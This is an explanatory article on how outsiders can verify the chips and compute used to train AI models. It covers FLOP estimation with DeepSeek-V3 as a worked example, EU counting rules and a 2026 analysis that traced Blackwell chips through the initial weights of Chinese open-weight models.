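# Verifying which chips and how much compute trained an AI model

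## What does it mean to verify how a model was trained?

Training verification is an attempt by people outside the company that made an AI model to establish what hardware trained it and how much computation the training took. Most proposals date from 2023 or later, and they draw heavily on cryptography, computer security and nuclear arms control.

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. A training run produces them, starting from initial values that are usually random. The developer's software feeds in a batch of data, calculates how a small change to each weight would improve the output, makes all the changes, and moves on to the next batch.

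This work runs on accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's Hopper generation and its successor, Blackwell. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring large training runs, describes hundreds or thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice and the chips constantly exchange results. Large runs therefore take place in data centres with fast links between the chips, and they leave a physical footprint.

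Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, in a training run. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. According to Shavit, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and an H100, one of the Hopper chips, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,600 days, or ten years, to perform that many operations. It would take longer in practice because chips in real runs fall well short of their peak.

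### Why the weights carry no label of origin

The file contains none of this history. A developer may publish a model card with it, describing the model and how it was made, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that model creators write these cards by hand and nobody can guarantee that they are accurate or complete. Anyone who has the weights can also copy them, rename them and leave out the card.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes reproducible builds, a way to verify ordinary software. An outsider compiles the published source code independently and compares the result, bit for bit, with the program on offer. A difference is a sign of tampering. With trained weights, this comparison fails even when everyone is honest. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the chip adds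 first, and on a busy cluster that order varies from moment to moment. The tiny differences compound over millions of updates, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights, and a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

Retraining every model to check it would be too expensive anyway. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government that did this would have to spend as much on compute as all the developers combined.

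Cesarano and Monperrus slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the record a developer keeps during training is the only authoritative account of where a model came from. Some weights files retain traces of the hardware, and a verifier who reruns a short stretch of training can get close to the original result, if not match it exactly. But both methods take a good deal of work, and neither identifies a model's origin as directly as a label would.

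### Who checks whom

In the literature, the prover is the party that makes a claim about a training run, and the verifier is the party that checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes the terms from computer security, where they go back to the 1980s. The prover may be a company or, under a treaty, a government that is responsible for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be a regulator, a rival state or an international inspectorate.

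Verifying how a model was trained requires an assumption about how dishonest the prover might be. Cryptographers traditionally considered two kinds of dishonest party. A "semi-honest" party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, while a "malicious" party may do anything. Protocols that protect against malicious parties tend to be inefficient. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed an intermediate kind, a party that will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught, which they thought was closer to real behaviour in business and diplomacy. Under their definition, honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, the "deterrence factor", which the protocol's designer chooses.

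Both Shavit and Choi et al. assume this covert adversary, so a verifier can inspect a random sample of chips or recheck a random part of a record rather than make cheating impossible. It can also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would. But Choi et al. accept that any check that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a lie about a handful of data points, and they aim to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data.

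In the weaker version of Aumann and Lindell's guarantee, a cheat keeps what it gained even when the honest parties catch it. Aumann and Lindell compare this to a bank robber who gets to keep the money. Training is similar because the developer may already have the finished weights by the time an inspector finds a forbidden run. Shavit concedes that copies can spread undetectably from then on. Suppose the gain from cheating is G, the penalty is L, and the probability of detection is ε. If exposure wiped out the gain, even odds of detection would deter a calculating cheat as soon as L exceeded G. If the cheat keeps the gain, L has to exceed G/ε, which is twice the gain at even odds and ten times the gain when ε is one in ten. Verification provides the chance of detection, but the penalty has to come from somewhere else, and a state that has already decided to abandon an agreement may not care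 about either.

### Five different claims

A statement like "this model was trained legally on 2,000 chips" bundles together several claims, and the evidence for each is different. Five need to stay apart:

1. Chip type: the training ran on a certain kind of accelerator, such as Hopper.
2. Particular chips and their location: these individual chips, in this building in this country, did the work.
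3. Total compute: the training took a stated number of FLOP.
4. Identity: the declared run produced this model, the one now on sale or in use.
5. Completeness: the declaration leaves nothing out, so no further training took place.

Proving one claim about a training run can leave the others unproven. Suppose a company called Larch declares that 2,000 Hopper chips in Norway ran for 50 days, performed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about a third of their peak) and produced the model that Larch has just published. A verifier studies the published weights and establishes beyond doubt that Hopper chips were involved, but nothing else in the declaration. Larch could have rented those chips in another country or run them for 200 days. The Norwegian run could have happened but produced an earlier model that Larch shelved, while the published one came from a different cluster. Larch could also have kept training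 the published model for months afterwards on other machines.

*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* is a November 2026 study of published model weights by Unemployment Labs. It reports evidence of which type of chip trained the models, but leaves open where the chips were and whether anyone broke the law.

Completeness differs from the other claims because it is a claim that something did not happen. No document about a run can show that there was no other run. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into checking that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the prover says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit the weaker check, so excellent evidence about the declared runs adds little if nobody is looking for undeclared ones. In Shavit's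 approach, a verifier who knows of every chip and can say what each one was doing can rule out a secret run. This guarantee covers only the chips accounted for in this way, and Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible for governments to find.

Some claims about how a model was trained can be verified with partial evidence, while others require a complete record. One good piece of evidence is enough to show that Blackwell chips helped train a model, but showing that no Blackwell chip was involved requires accounting for the model's whole history. Similarly, a verifier can show that a run used at least 10²⁵ FLOP by examining that run alone, but to show that a model stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, it must also rule out undeclared training. Violations are therefore easier to prove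 than compliance, and a developer that has followed every rule may still be unable to prove it.

Total compute is even harder to define when a model is made from other models. Cesarano and Monperrus list several ways to do this. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and merging averages the weights of several models with no new training. A merged model's compute could be counted as almost zero, or as all the compute that went into the models it was merged from. Someone has to decide which count to use before anyone can verify the total.

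### Why anyone asks

Chip export controls are the most immediate reason for verification. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to remote use. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence requirement now covers advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also adds licence requirements for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips might be diverted from there. Whether a training run was lawful can therefore depend on the type of chip, the country it was in and who owned the customer, and examining the chips cannot establish the last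 of these.

Compute also matters in domestic law, since some statutes attach duties to a model once its training passes a set number of FLOP, as counted by the developer. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the security company Mithril, Aguirre and Millet (2024) observed that documentation rules such as those in the EU AI Act rely on trust in the provider's own claims. They added that competitive pressure and many unplanned changes during development give developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a product.

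International agreements are the most ambitious use of verification, and so far a hypothetical one. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from the outside as one training a useful model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes limits on training compute as its working example. It presents compute as a proxy for the real goal, restricting dangerous AI, because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to write that goal down as a rule. Confirming compliance with a compute limit would therefore not establish whether a model is dangerous.

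### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Nearly every scheme for verifying training relies on a few standard tools from cryptography. The most basic is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short digest of fixed length. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives its two key properties. It is infeasible to find a file that produces a given digest, or to find two different files with the same digest. A common hash function turns a one-terabyte weights file into a 64-character digest, and changing a single weight produces a completely different digest.

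This lets a developer commit to a file without showing it. The developer publishes the digest and keeps the file secret. If a verifier later sees the file, it can recompute the digest, and a match shows that the developer has not changed the file since. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an auditing scheme, ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its training data and weights, and auditors then choose their questions.

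A digest hides a file only if nobody can guess the contents. Hashing a chip's name conceals very little, since anyone who has the digest can hash the names of all the plausible chips and see which one matches. The usual fix is to add a long random string before hashing.

A signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, this check identifies the signer, reveals any later change to the data, and lets the recipient show a third party who signed, so the signer cannot easily disown the statement.

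*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists training claims that include the data, code, settings, accelerator type, and start and end times. The developer signs these claims and binds them to the digest of the finished weights, so a customer can confirm that they belong to this file rather than another with a similar name.

A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true, because a false declaration can be signed too. Cesarano and Monperrus make the same point about hashes, which authenticate a file but carry no information about the process that produced it. Signed records, they argue, move the trust from the file to whoever signed. An intruder who controls the training cluster can obtain valid signatures for a corrupted model. How far a signature can be trusted therefore depends largely on who holds the key, and several proposals would build the key into the chip so that the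 developer does not hold it.

### The sources of evidence

*OVIG* (2026) reviews methods that test only the finished model and finds that they do not by themselves establish that a developer followed the declared training process. The alternatives all examine how the model was made. A verifier can replay parts of a training transcript, which is a record detailed enough to repeat the run. It can also ask for an attestation, which is a statement about a chip and its software signed with a key inside the hardware, or for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The table shows which of the five claims each source of evidence mainly addresses and the largest gap it leaves.

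| Source of evidence | Claim it mainly addresses | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimates | Total compute | Often depend on the developer's own figures |
| Traces in published weights | Chip type | Other chips may have done most of the training |
| Records kept by chips | Particular chips; total compute | Chips that keep no records |
| Signed hardware attestation | Chip type; particular chips | Only as sound as the hardware's own security |
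| Replay of a training transcript | Identity; total compute | Training outside the transcript |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Identity | Too costly for routine large-scale training |
| Declarations checked by inspectors | Location; completeness | Sites and chips unknown to the inspectors |

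## How is training compute counted, and how well can outsiders estimate it?

Developers and outsiders both calculate a model's training compute. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the two usual methods, counting the operations and working from chip time. Its publisher, Epoch AI, is a nonprofit research institute that uses both methods and keeps a public database of AI models.

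### Where the two formulas come from

To count operations, start with the weights, which usually go by the name of parameters in this context. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When one token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. The backward pass does two rounds of multiplying and adding, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to work out the correction to the parameter itself, and costs about four operations. That makes six per parameter per token:

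training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. In one worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

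training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the database, puts it at 30–50% for large runs, since chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by staff at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports where some of the rest went when the company trained its V3 model. Each training step took just under 20 seconds, including about two seconds of idle gaps between stages, and up to 20 of the processing units on each chip were busy moving data.

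Larch's declaration in the previous section comes from this formula. Its 2,000 Hopper chips could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 50 days at full speed, and 35% utilisation reduces that to 3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

### DeepSeek-V3, both ways

DeepSeek published the weights of V3 together with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which has the main inputs for both methods. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters, most of them in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few experts and uses about 37 billion parameters. The idle ones do no arithmetic, so N is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

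6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The training ran on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips to satisfy export rules. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, each chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run should have taken 2.64 million chip-hours. DeepSeek disclosed 2.664 million chip-hours, 1% more, for pre-training, the main stage in which the model learns from those 14.8 trillion tokens.

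The method is less precise than this close match suggests. Any utilisation from 30% to 50% would have been a reasonable guess, giving predictions from 3.08 million down to 1.85 million hours. The calculation shows only that DeepSeek's token count and hours are consistent with a utilisation of 34.6%, which is an ordinary value.

The later paper by Zhao and colleagues allows a check that doesn't require guessing utilisation. It reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the cluster's 2,048 chips would take about 54 days to process 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 2.67 million chip-hours.

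But Zhao and colleagues also report a utilisation of 38.9%, or 43.7% on another convention. Both are higher than 6ND would give, because 6ND counts only arithmetic that involves the model's parameters. Much of the arithmetic in attention, the step where a language model compares each token with others in the same text, does not involve them. Zhao and colleagues get about 250 billion operations per token when they include the necessary comparisons, whereas 6 × 37 billion gives 222 billion. Some engineers count the full grid of comparisons, although the model only needs to look back at earlier tokens. The speed the paper reports on that basis implies about 280 billion operations per token. The same run therefore took 3.3, 3.7 or 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on how one counts attention.

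*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an outside analysis, applies general scaling formulas to V3 and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, a little below the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all stages together.

This agreement is good evidence that DeepSeek's account is coherent, but much weaker evidence that it is true, because the token count, chip type and hours all come from DeepSeek. Outsiders can check only the parameters, by inspecting the published weights. Comparing the figures would not expose false ones that are consistent with each other. It would expose a careless lie, such as a claim to have trained V3 in 500,000 H800-hours, because the training would take 920,000 even at perfect utilisation of the 16-bit peak.

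### What belongs in the total

V3 is an easy case because it had one long pre-training run and very little training afterwards. Several features of other models, and a few of V3 itself, make training compute easier to dispute.

Estimates based on hardware depend on the number format used in training. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less exact numbers, and DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format. Denain and Wu assume a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H800 when a developer reports 8-bit training. Using that peak with the same 35% utilisation, DeepSeek's pre-training hours give an estimate of 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50% more than the operation count. Neither Epoch AI nor the European Commission gives 8-bit operations a lower weight in the total, even though chips perform them faster.

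Estimates for sparse models such as V3 will be too high if N includes all the parameters rather than only those active for each token. Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too many. It would also put V3 far above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act can class a model as posing systemic risk.

Compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training is harder to count. The model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six more, so the total depends on how many attempts the developer generated and how many it trained on. Chip-hours are a poor substitute for these counts because generating text uses the hardware inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation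 for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, though the appendix to the same article gives 1–10%. Across these ranges, the compute performed in one chip-hour could vary by a factor of 35.

In V3's case this hardly matters, since post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million hours. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute before post-training as during it, and that new techniques for "reasoning" models then made post-training worth scaling up. Disclosure of post-training compute hasn't kept pace. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said Grok 4 took ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. Without a figure for Grok 3, nobody can convert that ratio into FLOP.

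Training compute can also include compute spent on other models and on data. The European Commission asks providers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when they check whether it poses systemic risk. (For other general-purpose models, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts.) This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training data written by a model), even if some of that data is discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The count excludes compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public data. For a merged model, the compute of its parent models is added together.

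In distillation, the compute that trained the teacher model does not count towards the student's total, but the compute used to generate private training data for the student does. A small model can therefore owe much of its ability to a very large training run that its total leaves out. DeepSeek's V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the company's R1 series. Epoch AI leaves open the question of how to count the training compute of larger models that produce data for smaller ones.

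Finally, counts of training compute can leave out runs that never became a product. DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours exclude earlier research and trial runs. The guidelines also exclude research that helps only through what people learned from it, along with safety tests and other evaluations. The excluded share can be very large. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares over roughly the following year were 12.3% and 22.6%. The final runs' shares may be higher in FLOP, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, an inspector should expect a wide gap between the training compute an honest developer declares and what its chips could have done, and an undeclared run could be hidden in that gap.

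### How much error the rules allow

The Commission's guidelines let a provider use either formula, or any other method, as long as it documents its assumptions and believes the result is accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. That margin covers the whole range of answers for V3's attention arithmetic. It is more of a problem near a legal threshold, because a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

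The guidelines set this margin for people who have the training logs, and outsiders' estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI grades its database entries by 90% confidence intervals. Its best grade, "Confident", means within a factor of three in either direction, "Likely" means within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" means within a factor of about 31. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, speculative figures may rest on benchmark scores, leaks or partial information about hardware. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, also points to the need for standard methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures.

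### Estimates for developers that disclose little

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its data, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute behind the new model's scores. Epoch AI tested the method by holding out known models and estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, was 4.6 times too high. The table shows some of Epoch AI's figures for models released in 2025.

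| Model | Estimated FLOP | Stated confidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | "Significant uncertainty" | Vague company statements; scaling up from Grok 3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Hardware, training time, company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with Anthropic's other models |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
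| o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No figure; probably above 10²⁵ | Speculative | Likely base models; company resources |

These figures are uncertain. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to average about 57% of their 16-bit peak. That is above the usual range, but xAI could have reached it by doing part of the work in 8-bit numbers. The GPT-4.5 figure looks low beside Epoch AI's later cost estimates, which put its pre-training at around $200 million and the training of Grok 4 at $490 million. If both companies paid similar prices for compute, those costs would suggest roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. For Claude Opus 4, the "Speculative" label taken literally allows anything from 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI's note on the model gives a much narrower range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

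Performance is also becoming a worse guide to training compute. Epoch AI declined to use benchmark scores for reasoning models such as o3 because these models do extra computation while answering, so their scores no longer reflect training alone. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, but Epoch AI thinks it probably took less compute to train.

A regulator mostly wants to know whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out. It has since become less clear how much compute the largest models used. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, although it also estimated that compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.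 Either growth slowed sharply or, more plausibly, developers trained larger models without publishing enough for outsiders to tell.

### What an outsider can see

For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, an outsider can find N by counting the parameters and working out how many each token uses, because the model won't run properly without that information. The file doesn't record D, the number of training tokens. Researchers sometimes estimate D with the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* gets 13.4 trillion tokens for V3 this way, close to the reported 14.8 trillion. For other models the rule can be far off. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter, so the rule would have put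 its compute 3,000 times too low. Even with the weights, then, an outsider has to rely on what the developer says about the training data, and the total must also include the compute for any reinforcement learning.

Customers can send questions to a closed model but cannot download it, and N is usually missing too. Outsiders must rely on benchmark scores, executives' remarks about cost, and estimates of how much hardware the company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for five leading developers, but they combine research, training and service to customers. They can set an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, but they don't show how much of the capacity any one model used.

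Neither kind of outsider can learn anything about the chips from a total in FLOP. V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 2.64 million chip-hours on H800s at 35% utilisation. H100s have the same peak speed and would take the same time at that utilisation, so the total can't be used to distinguish the H800, which was made to comply with export rules, from the H100, which those rules restrict. Older A100s, at the 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that the Commission uses for them, would need about 8.7 million chip-hours at the same utilisation to reach the same total. Anyone who uses the hardware formula in reverse to infer the size of a Chinese developer's cluster has to assume a chip type first.

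## Can a finished model's weights show which chips it was made on?

An outsider can sometimes work out the chip type from the weights alone. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of open-weight models that used only files anyone can download. Unemployment Labs found that six recent models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same four companies have patterns that match Nvidia's Hopper chips.

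The patterns arise just before training, when a chip fills the weights with random numbers. They are strong evidence about the chip that generated those numbers, but weaker evidence about the chips that trained the model.

### How the number of cores affects the starting weights

Every weight needs a starting value before training can adjust it. The values look random, but a formula called a pseudorandom number generator produces them from a single number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same values, so engineers can repeat an experiment. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the generator in this case is Philox, which comes with PyTorch, the software behind most large models.

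Generating billions of numbers one at a time would be slow, so the chip shares the work among threads, which run in parallel. The seed gives each thread its own series of numbers. Thread 1 fills position 1 in a block of weights, thread 2 fills position 2, and so on. When every thread has placed one number, they go round again from the next empty position. Here is how the first eight positions would look with three threads (A, B and C) and with four, where A2 is the second number in thread A's series:

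| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

The number A2 is the same in both rows, but it is in position 4 with three threads and position 5 with four. The two layouts differ at every position after the third. In a larger example that Owen takes from DePue's analysis, going from 48 threads to 40 leaves only 6% of the values in the same place.

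On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. For a large block of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core:

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

By this arithmetic, the millionth weight in a block gets the fourth number from thread 188,992 on a Hopper chip, thread 90,688 on a B200 and thread 66,112 on a GB200. The first 270,336 positions get the same numbers on all three, so a block of that size or smaller can't be used to tell which of them it was made on.

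### What survives training

Training changes most weights a lot but barely changes a few. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Some tokens never appear in the training data, often because the developer reserved them for later use, so their rows keep almost exactly the values the random number generator gave them before training.

The other weights keep what Unemployment Labs calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. A weak relationship can still be strong evidence if there are enough weights. Statisticians use standard deviations, or sigma, to measure how far a result stands out from random variation. If n weights have a correlation of r with a set of candidate starting values, the match stands out by roughly r × √n sigma. A correlation of 0.01 gives 0.1 sigma across 100 weights, which is indistinguishable from chance,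 but about 49 sigma across 24 million weights.

### Why the size of the search matters

DePue didn't know the seed or the thread count, so he had to guess both. For each guess, his software regenerated the starting values and compared them with the traces in the published weights. According to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, the right seed with the wrong thread count gives the right numbers in the wrong positions. A guess therefore matches only if both are right.

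The search covered about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, enough to produce impressive matches by luck. Particle physicists usually require 5 sigma before announcing a discovery, because chance alone produces a result that strong only about once in 3.5 million tries. In six trillion tries, it should do so about 1.7 million times. Someone who reported the best of those matches as if it were the only one tried could therefore make any file of numbers appear to show evidence of Blackwell.

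The evidence therefore has to beat the best match that chance would produce in the whole search. A common approximation for the best of N independent tries is √(2 ln N) sigma, which gives 7.7 sigma for six trillion tries. Unemployment Labs uses a threshold of about 8. Its best evidence for each of the six models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test it reports reaches 20. The threshold rises very slowly as a search grows. If DePue had tried six trillion times as many combinations, the best chance match would still be only about 11 sigma.

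Luck is therefore not a serious explanation, but a mistake could be. A bug in the code or a wrong assumption about how unrelated weights behave can also produce a huge sigma value, so other checks matter more. DePue kept some weights out of the search and tested the winning combination on them without adjusting it. He also regenerated starting values on real chips. According to *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived, and a GB200 reproduced all of them. Those 13 rows still provide a lot of data to compare, because each row in a model of this size holds thousands of numbers.

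The last check used 24 models whose developers had publicly said which hardware they used. The method's result matched the developer's statement every time. One of the models was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose weights show the 152-core layout, and Nvidia had reported using the GB200 in one phase of the model's training.

### Six models from four developers

The table shows where each company's models change from one generation of chips to the next.

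| Developer | Last model matched to Hopper | Models matched to Blackwell | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

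The six models may come from only five large training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs thinks it may be K3 with more post-training. If so, it inherited its Blackwell trace from K3. Similarly, if a company that had never used a Blackwell chip downloaded K3 and continued training it on Hopper chips, the new model would still carry the Blackwell trace.

A single model file can hold traces of several chips. Moonshot posted Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3 and built it on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. A developer that adds a new component to an old model has to fill the new weights with random numbers, and those numbers carry the layout of the chip that generated them. DeepSeek released its two V4 models in the same month with different layouts, so DeepSeek seems to have had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell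 system.

Other Chinese developers show no sign of the switch. DePue found that the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no Nvidia trace in LongCat-2.0 from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained the model entirely on another kind of specialised AI chip. That result is consistent with Meituan's account but doesn't confirm it, since a model can lack a readable trace for other reasons.

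### How precisely the trace identifies a chip

The core count distinguishes Hopper from Blackwell, but not chips within the same row of the earlier table. The H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 cores. DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they used H800s for their older models, and the weights are consistent with that, but would look the same if the companies had used H100s. The method is useful for export controls largely because the core count happens to change between Hopper and the more tightly restricted Blackwell.

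The one alternative to Blackwell that DePue identified is a specially configured AMD MI300X, which can produce the same 148-core and 152-core layouts. To rule it out, he used very slight differences between AMD and Nvidia chips' results for one of the calculations involved. Owen reports that the two makers' chips disagree on 377 values for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and that the published weights match Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none.

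The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs still considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. It would be surprising if three more companies had done that independently. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so the AMD explanation would still involve a controlled chip.

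### From starting a model to training it

The direct evidence covers only the step that fills the weights with random numbers, which happens once, before weeks or months of training. The method therefore can't rule out that a developer started a model on Blackwell chips and did most of the training on other chips.

The cluster that creates a model's starting weights usually trains it too, since the program that creates the weights normally goes straight on to train them. In all 24 known cases, the chips that created the starting weights matched the training hardware the developer disclosed, which is helpful evidence but not decisive. If the chips differed for one model in ten, a sample of 24 would still show perfect agreement about 8% of the time. Developers that publish their hardware may also behave differently from those that don't. And Nemotron-3 Ultra counts as a match even though its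 report names the GB200 for only one phase.

DePue stated the result more strongly on X than in the analysis. His post, quoted in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. The analysis says the trace supports "without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips did the training. Some of the press also made the stronger claim, including Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, which reported strong evidence that the developers had used Blackwell for training. The wording in the analysis is better because the evidence makes a very strong case that Blackwell chips started these models, but only a good circumstantial case that they trained them.

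The weights don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access to them. A chip leaves the same trace whether it was in Shenzhen or rented in Malaysia, so identifying the type of chip doesn't establish a breach of export law.

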